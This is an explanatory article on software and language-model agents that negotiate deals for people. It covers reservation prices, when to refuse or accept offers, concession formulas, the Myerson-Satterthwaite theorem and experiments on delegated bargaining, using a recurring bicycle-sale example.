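# Software agents that bargain for people and can refuse a deal

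## Bargaining, walking away and acting through an agent

In delegated bargaining, a person or firm, called the principal, gives a representative the authority to make, accept and refuse offers. The principal bears the consequences. Lawyers and brokers have long done this work. Researchers have also built software for it since the 1990s, and by 2026 some companies and private sellers use such software to bargain over real contracts and goods. The software that holds this authority is called the agent. In most recent systems, a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, writes the agent's messages and chooses its offers.

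Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a used bicycle because a repair shop will pay $60 for it any day. A buyer will pay no more than $80 because that is what a bicycle is worth to her, and she hasn't found another one. These limits are their reservation prices. A party's outside option is what it gets by leaving without a deal. The seller would get $60 from the shop, and the buyer would keep her money but have no bicycle. Reservation prices depend on outside options. If a neighbour offers the buyer an equally good bicycle for $70, her reservation price drops to $70 because she has no reason to pay this seller more.

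Any price between the seller's limit of $60 and the buyer's limit of $80 leaves both better off than no deal, so there are gains from trade, and the surplus is $20. At $72 the seller gains $12 and the buyer $8; at $65 the seller gains $5 and the buyer $15. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write b for the buyer's reservation price, s for the seller's and p for the price. The buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. These gains always add up to b − s, so the price only divides the surplus. If the buyer would pay at most $50, b would be below s and every price would leave at least one party worse off than walking away, so the right outcome would be no deal. Since neither party can see the other's limit, neither knows at the start whether a deal is possible.

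### The power to leave

*Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation* (Binmore and Vulkan, 1997) sets out a model of bargaining for software agents. A party that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it and leave, or refuse it and keep bargaining. The option to leave matters even when nobody uses it, because it sets the worst price the other side can impose.

A bicycle sale illustrates their argument. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer will pay at most $80, needs a bicycle by Friday evening and has no alternative. If he loses little by waiting, he can wait until then and make a final offer of $79.99. A buyer who cares only about money will accept, because she gains one cent by buying and nothing by refusing. If she can buy the neighbour's bicycle for $70, however, she will refuse $79.99, because she gains $10 by leaving, and the seller can get at most $70. The alternative lowers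 the price he can get by almost $10, even if she never visits the neighbour.

A buyer whose agent cannot walk away does worse than either. If she tells it to buy the bicycle and sets no limit, $79.99 is no longer the most she could pay. The seller can ask for $90 or $150, and the agent can delay but must eventually pay. A reservation price protects a principal only if the agent can refuse a worse offer.

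Deadlines can undo some of this protection. Binmore and Vulkan criticised an early system at British Telecom for ending negotiations at a fixed time that the agents could learn, because this artificially created the Friday evening problem. They preferred a random stopping time, so that agents could not wait for the last moment.

The other side can also leave, which limits how hard an agent can usefully push. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a competition in which researchers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Opposing agents routinely walked away from one agent whose designer had told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning.

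The seller's last-minute demand for $79.99 closely resembles the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and otherwise both get nothing. Both know the rules, and they usually play only once, which leaves little room for building a reputation. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers. Someone who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up a dollar and costs the proposer nine. A bicycle buyer may likewise prefer to go without the bicycle rather than let the seller take practically the whole surplus, but an agent given only her $80 limit will pay the $79.99.

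### Good refusals and bad ones

A seller's agent is justified in refusing a buyer when every deal the buyer would accept is worse for the seller than the outside option. For example, if the buyer will pay no more than $55 and a shop will pay $60, the agent walks away.

Suppose instead that the buyer offers $64. The seller would gain $4 by accepting. The agent estimates that if it holds out, there is a two-thirds chance that the buyer will come up to $72, for a gain of $12, and a one-third chance that she will leave. Holding out is then worth $8 on average, twice the gain from accepting. Turning down the $64 is a strategic refusal. It earns the seller more on average, but one time in three it loses a deal that the seller would have been glad to have.

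Holding out for $72 beats taking $64 only if the chance of getting $72 is above one in three. Suppose the buyer writes that $64 is all the cash she has and that her train leaves in ten minutes. If the agent has good reason to believe her, and the chance of getting $72 is closer to one in ten, holding out has an expected gain of $1.20, compared with a certain gain of $4 from accepting. Refusing would then be a mistaken refusal, because the principal, knowing what the agent knew, would have wanted the offer accepted. It would still be a mistake even if the buyer unexpectedly found another $8.

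The opposite error is mistaken acceptance. The agent agrees to $55, perhaps because the buyer was friendly and persistent, and the seller is $5 worse off than if the agent had taken the bicycle to the shop.

Strategic and mistaken refusals can produce identical records, in which the agent turns down $64 and no sale follows. To tell them apart, we need to know what information the agent had and what the principal wanted. The averages above count every dollar equally, which suits a firm that closes thousands of small contracts. But a seller who must pay rent tomorrow might prefer a certain $64 to a good chance of $72, and for that seller the strategic refusal was a mistake. A lost deal also doesn't always mean that an agent bargained badly. Bergemann and colleagues cite a theorem, published by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983, which shows that when both limits are private, no set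 of bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless it forces someone into a loss, rewards people for misstating their limits or needs money from outside. Even faultless agents will therefore sometimes fail to agree when the seller would accept $60 for a bicycle and the buyer would pay $80.

The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is a poor measure of an agent because some deals are worse for the client than no deal. If a seller has ten bicycles, each worth $60 to her, and four of the ten buyers will pay at most $50, an agent that makes no mistakes closes at most six deals. An agent that accepts every offer closes all ten, but loses the seller at least $10 on each of those four.

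In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between LLM agents, which reached agreement in 98.9% of them. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of cases, so a high deal rate doesn't show that agents bargain well. A low rate doesn't show it either, since it could come from stubbornness. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues held among five leading models, the model that captured the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It is more useful to compare the number of deals with the number of negotiations in which a worthwhile deal existed, but outside the laboratory nobody usually knows that second number.

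### From Kasbah to language models

*Kasbah*, a 1996 paper by Chavez and Maes of the MIT Media Lab, described a website where people's agents bought and sold goods. Its example of a seller with a deadline was a graduating student with a bicycle to sell before leaving school. A user gave a selling agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a date. The agent opened at the desired price and lowered it along a curve the user chose, reaching the lowest price by the last day. With a desired price of $100, a floor of $60, ten days and a straight-line decline, it would ask for $80 on day five, when the buyer in the example could first afford the bicycle. These agents used no machine learning, and users could require their own approval before a deal became final.

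The group removed that approval step in a revised version, which it tried on 171 people at a symposium on 30 October 1996. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe the trial in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. They gave each person three objects and 50 units of play money, which could be exchanged for wine at the end of the day at 70 units a bottle. Agents were bound by any offer they made or accepted, and their owners learned of the sale by pager. Of 625 agents, 510 made deals.

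That is a deal rate of 82%, which is hard to interpret for the reasons just given. The organisers added their own agents shortly before closing to hand out the remaining goods. Anyone holding fewer than 70 units at the end had worthless money and was happy to spend it on anything. Some participants also bought more than they could pay for, because each agent had its own price limit and none had the owner's total budget.

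In early tests, people seemed uneasy about letting an agent buy for them when they could not predict its behaviour, so the designers made the agents simpler. They concluded that users' trust would limit such agents more than the state of AI would. Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, later built a version for the whole campus, where agents also closed deals for their owners.

Binmore and Vulkan's 1997 review drew on their experience with ADEPT, the British Telecom system. Preparing a customer's price quotation at British Telecom involved up to six departments, and ADEPT used an agent in place of each one to bargain over price, deadline and quality of service. The programmers had given these agents rules of thumb from human negotiation. Binmore and Vulkan thought this was dangerous because a newcomer could program an agent to exploit the rules. They wanted designers to work out the best strategy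 mathematically, so that the principal would only have to state preferences truthfully and the agent would bluff when it helped.

In an MIT marketplace experiment that Binmore and Vulkan cite, users consistently lied to their own agents, hoping to gain by seeming tougher than they were. Similar problems arose with ADEPT. Such lies can make an agent refuse a deal that its user would accept. If the bicycle seller would take $60 but tells the agent $70, the agent will correctly follow its instructions and turn away a buyer who can pay only $65.

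For years afterwards, most negotiating software exchanged numbers under fixed rules rather than words. Bergemann and colleagues date the change to 2017 and 2018, when researchers trained systems to haggle in sentences, though many still relied on templates. LLMs removed the need for templates, but general-purpose models sometimes accept deals below their principal's limit and fail to walk away when no good deal exists. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. The Kasbah agents could not accept a price below the limit because their code never let the asking price fall that low.

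### Where agents bargain for real in 2026

The best-documented case in consumer resale is FishBargain, an LLM agent that Alibaba built for private sellers on Xianyu, one of China's largest second-hand platforms. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of sellers have tested it. The agent answers buyers when the seller is away and bargains based on the seller's bottom price. A dedicated component extracts the buyer's offer from the chat, because LLMs have trouble with prices, especially relative ones such as "20% off". Another picks the next move from a short list that includes closing the deal, countering, and rejecting. When the agent rejects an offer, it sticks to the bottom price and keeps talking, which leaves the buyer to decide whether to walk away.

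In Kong and colleagues' evaluation, the full system reached a deal in 69.3% of dialogues, against 55.3% for a baseline without the added components. Their price measure scores a sale by how far the price is from the seller's bottom price towards the listed price. The full system averaged about 15% and the baseline 5%. For a bicycle listed at $100 with a bottom price of $60, those scores correspond to roughly $66 and $62. The full system was therefore still selling close to the bottom price, and the measure does not account for what the buyers would have paid. Another LLM, GPT-4o, judged whether a deal had occurred and at what price, so these figures are weaker evidence than completed sales would be.

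*FaMA* (2025), a paper on a broader marketplace assistant, describes FishBargain as negotiating for sellers on Xianyu without their direct intervention. The bottom price is then the seller's main protection.

Procurement, or firms' purchasing from suppliers, involves far larger sums. PYMNTS reports that AI negotiators at Maersk, Vodafone and Walmart conclude more binding contracts than human teams could handle. Liang and Xu add that the software firms Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, and that Alibaba's Accio supplies agents that bargain over suppliers' prices. Much of the appeal is that agents can negotiate small contracts, which a purchasing department doesn't have the resources to negotiate one by one.

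An agreement can be binding even if the model did not decide on it alone. According to Liang and Xu, a production system is typically surrounded by approval rules, databases for checking costs, procedures for escalating hard cases, and points at which a human must sign. An agent inside such a system may have full authority over a small order within set limits and none over a large one. Public accounts seldom include a given company's limits, and PYMNTS reports that governance is lagging behind use.

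Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) argues that systems that complete purchases for consumers are not yet practical, partly because people do not trust agents to negotiate binding prices. Cognizant, an IT services company, was presenting its own remedy, so it had a reason to stress the problem. In its demonstration, ordinary code receives both sides' limits in confidence and sets the price halfway between the seller's floor and the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the catalogue price. The bicycle, if listed at $80 or more, would sell for $70. No LLM picks a number, and the consumer approves the purchase.

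Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run experiments with its own staff, including Project Deal, in which agents traded real belongings with no human sign-off. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books after a short chat about their reading tastes. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. Without that information, even an agent that bargains well can mistakenly refuse a book that its principal would want.

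Companies that build such agents have not yet settled how much authority to give them. In October 2026, NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about norms for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company was considering how often an agent should stop to ask its user for guidance, and whether it should carry a digitally signed document stating the user's instructions.

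## How a software agent decides to accept, counter or refuse

If a buyer will pay at most $80 for a bicycle and the seller asks $76, accepting would leave her $4 better off, while refusing might get her a lower price or no bicycle at all. Her agent therefore needs a rule, beyond the $80 limit, for when to turn down an offer it could accept. Designers have used several kinds of rule, from a curve fixed in advance to a few lines of advice for an LLM.

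### One turn

Bergemann and colleagues give each LLM agent a prompt with its role, its reservation price, the formula for its gain, a description of the item and the commands it can use. The prompt also includes bargaining advice, such as opening aggressively and pacing concessions. During the negotiation, the agent receives all earlier offers and messages and can look up the item's past high and low prices. It never receives the other side's reservation price, so it has to estimate how the other side will respond.

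Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, divide this estimate into the other party's reservation price, its urgency, and its stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Each new offer is evidence about all three. Suppose the buyer's agent first thinks the bicycle seller's limit is equally likely to be $60 or $74, and the seller then drops from $80 to $76. If a seller with a $60 limit would make that cut 60% of the time, and a seller with a $74 limit 20% of the time, the probability that the limit is $60 rises from 50% to 75%. If a seller with a $60 limit would accept $66 two times in three, and a seller with a $74 limit never would, the agent has a 50% chance of getting the bicycle for $66.

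An LLM may not do this arithmetic at all. Zhang and colleagues have each agent report its estimate of a simulated counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, then compare that estimate with the true values. They also run the negotiation after giving the agent either the correct probabilities or the true values. If the agent still bargains badly, it is choosing badly rather than misjudging the other side. Some counterparts write messages whose tone reflects their stance, while others reveal little. The tone never changes the price a counterpart has committed to.

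The agent must then turn its choice into an action that binds its principal. Bergemann and colleagues' system has separate commands for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, sending a message and quitting. An agent can use up to three commands in a turn, so it can reject $76 and offer $66 in the same turn. Only the offer command creates an offer, so if the agent writes in a message that it could perhaps manage $70, the seller has no $70 offer to accept. In ordinary conversation, by contrast, it is often unclear whether someone who mentions a price is making an offer, suggesting a possibility or talking about the market.

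Quitting, unlike rejecting an offer, ends the negotiation at once. If nobody quits or accepts an offer, the negotiation ends without a deal after ten rounds. In about 35% of Bergemann and colleagues' scenarios, no price suits both sides, so the best an agent can do is quit or let the rounds run out.

### Concession curves

Before LLMs, designers usually wrote the whole decision as a formula. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings (1997), in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, described several families of tactics for the agents of ADEPT, the British Telecom system. The best known, like the curves in Kasbah, makes each offer depend only on how much time has passed. For a buyer whose range of prices runs from L up to a limit of H, the offer at time t is

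offer(t) = L + α(t) × (H − L), where α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t/T)^(1/β).

T is the deadline, and κ sets the opening offer. Since α rises from κ to 1, the offer reaches the buyer's limit exactly at the deadline. A seller's agent uses 1 − α(t) instead and comes down from H to L. β controls the shape of the curve. Sierra and colleagues call an agent with β below 1 "Boulware"; it barely changes its offer until time has almost run out. An agent with β above 1 is a "Conceder" and approaches its limit early. They also give an exponential version, α(t) = κ^((1 − t/T)^β), which makes the agent wait even longer before conceding when β is small.

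For a bicycle buyer who opens at $50 and has a limit of $80, the formula gives these offers:

| Share of the time used | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Straight line (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 20% | $50 | $56 | $72 |
| 50% | $51 | $65 | $76 |
| 90% | $68 | $77 | $79 |
| 100% | $80 | $80 | $80 |

The curve also determines when the agent accepts. The agent works out its next counter-offer and accepts the other side's offer if that offer is at least as good. If the seller asks $76 and doesn't move, the Conceder agent accepts after 49% of the negotiating time, the straight-line agent after 87% and the Boulware agent after 97%, although all three have the same limit. Whether the buyer's agent refuses $76 at the halfway point therefore depends on a number that its designer chose and the buyer has probably never seen. None of the three agents estimates whether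 the seller will go any lower.

Two agents that both follow such curves always reach a deal if their ranges overlap and they share a deadline, because each reaches its limit when time runs out. Sierra and colleagues prove this for negotiations over one issue, and note that other tactics don't guarantee a deal. For instance, an imitating agent raises its offer by £2 after the other side has come down by £2, and two imitators could go on forever without a time limit. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, used simulations to test a later version of the model, in which an agent explicitly rejects once the deadline has passed. Until then the agent can only accept or counter, so it keeps making offers even when no deal with the seller is possible.

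### When to take the offer on the table

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, surveyed existing agents and found that the most common test for accepting an offer was to compare it with the agent's own next offer. To find out whether this was a good test, they took three of the best agents from a 2010 competition and replaced the part of each that decided when to accept with other rules. They tried each rule in 2,520 negotiations of up to three minutes, in four scenarios that ranged from buying a laptop to agreeing on tobacco control. The agent scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal.

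| The agent accepts | Share ending in a deal | Average score of a deal | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| any offer worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| any offer worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| any offer worth at least 0.2 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| any offer as good as its own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| anything once 95% of the time has passed | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
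| by a combined rule | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

Apart from rounding, an agent's overall score is the share of its negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by its average score per deal. Baarslag and colleagues call the trade-off between these two the acceptance dilemma. The agent that held out for 0.9 got excellent terms when it reached a deal, but it came last overall because it reached too few.

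The combined rule accepts any offer as good as the agent's own next offer. Once 98% of the time has passed, it also accepts an offer that matches the best one from the preceding 2%, because the remaining time will probably bring nothing better. This fixes a weakness of the common test, which fails when neither side's bidding formula concedes enough before the deadline. A fixed threshold has a different weakness, which is that the best value depends on the negotiation. It was around 0.6 in a hard-fought sale of bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for two people shopping for groceries together, so an agent tuned for one would do worse at the other.

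These results favour agents that wait and then settle, because waiting carried no penalty and every deal was worth at least as much as no deal. Accepting an offer in the last seconds therefore always made sense. The opponents could not accept offers, which isolated the effect of the rule but removed one way real negotiations end. A buyer with a good outside option would need the combined rule to include a minimum acceptable value, and a buyer in a hurry would not want to wait until the last 2% of the time.

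### What holding out is worth

The combined rule treats recent offers as a rough forecast of the offers still to come. With a proper forecast, an agent can calculate what refusing is worth. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, do this by working backwards from the end. Let v(j) be the value of continuing when j more offers are to come, and C the cost of waiting for each of them. When no offers remain, v(0) = 0. Before that,

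v(j) = average of max(next offer, v(j − 1)) − C.

The agent should accept the current offer if it is worth at least v(j), the value of continuing, and refuse it otherwise. If it refuses, it will accept the next offer unless continuing is again worth more.

Suppose the bicycle seller's prices are random between $60 and $80, so the buyer gains between $0 and $20, and waiting is free. With one offer still to come, continuing is worth the average gain of $10. With two to come, there is a 50% chance that the next one gives her more than $10, in which case she gains $15 on average. Otherwise she refuses it and expects $10 from the last. Continuing is therefore worth $12.50, and her agent should refuse any price above $67.50. With ten offers to come, it should refuse anything above about $62.80. If each wait costs her $2, continuing with two offers to come is worth only $9.60, and the agent should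 accept any price up to $70.40.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't accept an offer after refusing it and that refusals don't affect what the seller does next. Real sellers react to refusals and may leave after a few. The agent can allow for this by including in the calculation the chance that no further offer comes.

In the negotiation from the start of this section, the seller has offered the bicycle at $76. If the agent refuses, it has a 50% chance of getting the bicycle for $66 and otherwise gets no bicycle. Accepting is worth $80 − $76 = $4, and refusing is worth half of $80 − $66, which is $7. The agent should refuse, and this holds as long as the chance of getting the bicycle for $66 is above two in seven, or about 29%.

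An overly optimistic forecast makes an agent refuse offers it should accept. If the true chance is 25%, refusing is worth $3.50, and an agent that puts the chance at 50% refuses an offer worth more than that. In experiments by Baarslag and Hindriks, one version of their agent predicted future offers from the best offer in each stretch of the negotiation. It overestimated how far opponents would concede and held out for too much. A more cautious version, which assumed that offers could fall anywhere between zero and a high estimate of the best one, did significantly better.

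LLM agents usually have no such formula. The prompt in Bergemann and colleagues' system requires the agent to calculate its own gain before committing to a price, which guards against accepting a loss. On holding out, the prompt gives only general advice about opening offers and concessions, so the model has to judge how much continuing to bargain is worth.

### Refusals the buyer would not have made

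The comparison of $7 with $4 leaves out anything the buyer didn't mention. Suppose she needs the bicycle tomorrow morning and will pay $5 for a taxi if her agent is still bargaining then, whether or not the price later falls. Refusing is now worth only $2, so she would want the agent to accept the $76 offer. Any waiting cost above $3 reverses the decision.

A cost of ending up without a bicycle has a weaker effect, because the buyer pays it only if the deal fails. If that cost is $5, refusing is worth $4.50, still slightly more than accepting. She should accept $76 only if the cost exceeds $6. This kind of cost belongs in the reservation price. Someone who loses $5 by having no bicycle would pay up to $85, and an agent given that limit would choose correctly. But a reservation price cannot represent the cost of waiting. The buyer could make her agent accept $76 sooner by telling it that her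 limit is $87, but then it might also pay $86.

Binmore and Vulkan gave each party in their model a cost for every unit of delay, separate from its reservation price. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, such costs determine who gets the larger share. Recent tests of LLM agents mostly leave out how urgently the principal needs a deal. Bergemann and colleagues' payoff formula values a deal in round ten as highly as the same deal in round one. Zhang and colleagues give the simulated counterpart a level of urgency, but assign the agent under test only a reservation price. An agent could therefore score well on both tests and still be a poor bargainer for a buyer in a hurry.

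The agent could ask its user about her preferences. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding propose an agent that decides at every stage how much to ask, since each question takes the user's time and patience. In the bicycle case, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that waiting costs the buyer $5 or nothing. If it doesn't ask, it refuses, for an average gain of $4.50. If it asks, it accepts for a gain of $4 when she is in a hurry and refuses for a gain of $7 when she isn't, which averages $5.50. Asking adds $1 on average, so it is worthwhile if the question bothers her by less than that.

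Risk aversion, a preference for a certain gain over a larger average one, can reverse the decision even without any hidden cost. Economists often describe a risk-averse person with a curve on which each further dollar adds less satisfaction, such as the square root of the gain. Accepting $76 then scores √4 = 2, and refusing scores half of √14, or about 1.87, so she would accept. Few people are this cautious about a few dollars, and the agent's averages are probably a good guide for small purchases. But if she were buying a flat and every figure were 10,000 times as large, the agent would refuse a certain gain of $40,000 for an even chance of $140,000 or nothing, and many buyers would strongly object.

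Goodwill can also be a reason to accept. If the seller runs the local repair shop and would remember the haggling, refusing loses the buyer some of his goodwill even if the price comes down, and she should accept if that goodwill is worth more than $3 to her. She may also simply care about him. Suppose his limit is $60 and she values each dollar he gains at 25 cents. If she accepts $76, he gains $16, which is worth $4 to her and brings her total to $8 with her own $4 gain. If she refuses, she has an even chance of a deal at $66, in which he gains only $6, and that chance is worth $7.75 to her in total. She would therefore prefer to accept, but her agent considers only the price and would refuse.

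A firm has much less reason for such caution. If it faces the same choice in 10,000 separate purchases, it gains $40,000 by accepting and about $70,000 by refusing. Luck matters less over more purchases. Refusing turns out worse than accepting half the time for a single purchase, about 5% of the time over ten, and less than 0.001% of the time over a hundred. A firm can therefore rationally instruct its agent to refuse offers that a person making one purchase should take. Any particular failure also usually hurts a firm less than it hurts a person.

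This argument depends on the outcomes being independent. If the agent estimates a 50% chance but the true chance is 25%, the same error affects all 10,000 purchases, and refusing loses about $5,000 compared with accepting. Averaging also doesn't help the individual customers of a company that runs one agent for 10,000 separate buyers. The average gain would be $7, but half of the customers would have no bicycle.

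### Deals that private information prevents

Private information makes even faultless agents miss some worthwhile deals. Suppose a seller has an item that she can part with at no cost, and buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. She names one take-it-or-leave-it price. At a price of p, a share (100 − p)/100 of buyers accept, so she earns an average of p × (100 − p)/100 per buyer. That is $24 at a price of $40, $25 at $50 and $24 at $60. Her best price is $50, at which half the buyers refuse, even though a sale at a lower price would leave both sides better off than no sale.

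Almost every buyer values the item above the seller's cost of zero, yet half of them leave without buying. If all had bought, the surplus would have averaged $50 per buyer. The half who do buy value the item at $75 on average, which comes to $37.50 per buyer across the whole group, so a quarter of the surplus is lost. That share is smaller than the half of trades lost because the buyers who leave have the least to gain. The seller has made no mistake, because she cannot tell a buyer who values the item at $40 from one who values it at $90 and says $40, and a price low enough for the first would give up too much profit on the second.

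When everyone knows that the seller's cost is zero, there is an easy remedy: let the buyer name the price, and she will accept anything above nothing. The remedy fails if her limit is private too, because the buyer then has the same reason to hold out. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other remedy fully works either. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap. Both parties care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

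- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does;
- each party does best by being honest about their value, if the other is honest;
- neither party, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money.

The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, even though it requires honesty. For any bargaining game with settled strategies, one could build a machine that asks both parties for their true values and then bluffs for them exactly as they would have. The results would be the same and neither party would have a reason to lie to the machine, so better strategy alone cannot remove the loss.

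However, getting both traders to report their values honestly requires a large subsidy. Suppose both values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. A buyer has no reason to understate her value if her report doesn't affect the price she pays, and charging her the seller's value achieves this. For the same reason, the seller should receive the buyer's value. But then the seller receives more than the buyer pays in every sale, and the shortfall is the entire surplus. In this case, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula for the smallest sufficient subsidy gives an average of $16.67 per pair of traders, which equals the average surplus if they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher.

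Without a subsidy, the parties can still do fairly well. Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss a game, first analysed by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which both sides name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing, in which

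- a seller with limit s asks for (2/3)s + 25;
- a buyer with limit b offers (2/3)b + 8.33.

The bicycle seller, whose limit is $60, asks for $65. The buyer, whose limit is $80, offers $61.67. They make no deal, although the $20 gap between their limits left room for one. The seller asked for more than the lowest acceptable price and the buyer offered less than her highest, each by a sensible amount given what they know. If the buyer's limit were $90, she would offer $68.33 and they would trade at $66.67. In general, they trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25.

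That condition holds for 9 out of every 32 pairs, whereas half of all pairs could trade at a gain, so the procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile deals. The pairs that trade gain $50 on average. Averaged over all pairs, the surplus is 9/32 of $50, or $14.06, which is 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no set of rules can do better for values spread in this way without a subsidy or the power to force people to take part.

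Cognizant's arbiter also sets the price halfway between the two reported limits, so a buyer with a limit of $80 who reports only $70 gets the bicycle for $65 instead of $70. Once both sides' agents learn to misstate their limits in their own favor, the losses are the same as in the game above. The losses are larger when a marketplace runs the trading for its own profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a broker who controls the channel earns most by allowing a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's, which stops three quarters of the worthwhile deals and eliminates half of the surplus.

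A simpler procedure replaces haggling with a price fixed in advance at $50. Each side only has to say yes or no, so neither has a reason to bluff. In the evenly spread case, this achieves 75% of the possible surplus, not far below the 84% that the best haggling can reach. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows more generally that a suitable fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

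Some bargains fall outside the theorem. If a seller's limit can only be $1 or $4, and a buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that bargaining can also be fully efficient when the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or when the price is large enough relative to their wealth to change how much they value the item. Full efficiency may also be possible for firms that buy in bulk, because they can bargain over quantity as well as price. According to *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, McAfee showed in 1991 that the impossibility can disappear when quantities vary continuously.

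## How instructing an agent changes what a person will accept

A bargaining agent needs its instructions before the first offer arrives. A bicycle seller who haggles for himself decides only about the offers he gets, with the buyer in front of him. If an agent haggles for him, he has to decide beforehand what it should do with $62, $65 or $71, although most of those offers will never come. In several experiments, people who had to decide in advance accepted fewer poor offers than people who decided after receiving an offer.

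### Deciding before the offer arrives

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), tested 145 people recruited online. Each person answered one offer in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, and one in a variant called the impunity game, where a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps their own share. Refusing in the impunity game therefore doesn't punish the proposer.

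The players divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. Participants believed the offers came from other participants, but a script always offered them 2 or 3 tickets. If the bicycle seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $80, a similar offer to the seller would be $62 or $63.

One group of 49 people answered each offer when it came. Another 48 programmed a computer agent, marking in advance which of the possible offers it should accept. The remaining 48 gave the same kind of list to another person, who would act for them. Across both games, people accepted 53% of the unfair offers when they answered directly, 37% through the programmed agent and 38% through the instructed human. They accepted unfair offers more often in the impunity game (65%) than in the ultimatum game (19%), but the effect of using a representative did not differ reliably between the games.

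The computer agent had no discretion because the participants had fixed all of its answers. The acceptance rate was practically the same when a human agent followed instructions. The drop of about 16 percentage points therefore comes from giving instructions in advance, and the experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave if it made its own decisions.

De Melo and colleagues suggest that someone who must answer every possible offer looks for a rule that makes the answers consistent, and that fairness is an obvious rule. If so, answering every offer in advance should have the same effect without an agent. In *Social decisions and fairness change*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) tested this by asking some people to write down their answers to all the possible offers and then play for themselves. Economists call this the strategy method and use it to learn what people would do in situations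 that may never arise. Answering this way lowered acceptance as much as programming an agent did.

| Participants | Answering directly | Programming an agent | Another way of deciding in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (2017) | 53% | 37% | 38% (instructing a person) |
| 198 (2018) | 62% | 39% | none |
| 300 (2018) | 60% | 45% | 46% (strategy method) |

The same three researchers ran all of these experiments on one American online labour pool, with small prizes, so a replication by other researchers with larger sums would be valuable. Still, the gap was at least 14 points in every experiment.

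Earlier findings on the strategy method are mostly consistent with this. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ultimatum experiments by Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van de Kuilen, in which proposers offered larger shares and responders were more likely to reject unfair offers when the method was used. Blount and Bazerman found that people cared even more about fairness when they considered the offers one at a time than when they saw them all at once.

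Some studies found little or no effect. Brandts and Charness found no difference between advance and immediate decisions, although they used the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, in which nobody accepts or refuses a share of a sum. Some researchers also found no difference between people and the agents those people had programmed, in settings that included economic exchanges and parking. In a game of trust and revenge, Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld found that programming an agent left trust unchanged and slightly increased revenge. The effect seems fairly reliable when people respond to unfair offers, but there is little reason to expect it in every kind of bargaining.

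### Fairer or just tougher

A person may refuse a low offer out of fairness or out of greed. In a 2004 study described by de Melo and colleagues, Grosz, Kraus and Talman used Colored Trails, a game that resembles negotiation by alternating offers. People programmed their agents to be more demanding than they themselves were when they played directly. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that programming an agent brought people's decisions closer to those of rational game-theoretic models. Such a model would accept 2 tickets in the ultimatum game, so their finding suggests that programming an agent makes people more willing to accept low offers, the opposite of what de Melo and colleagues found.

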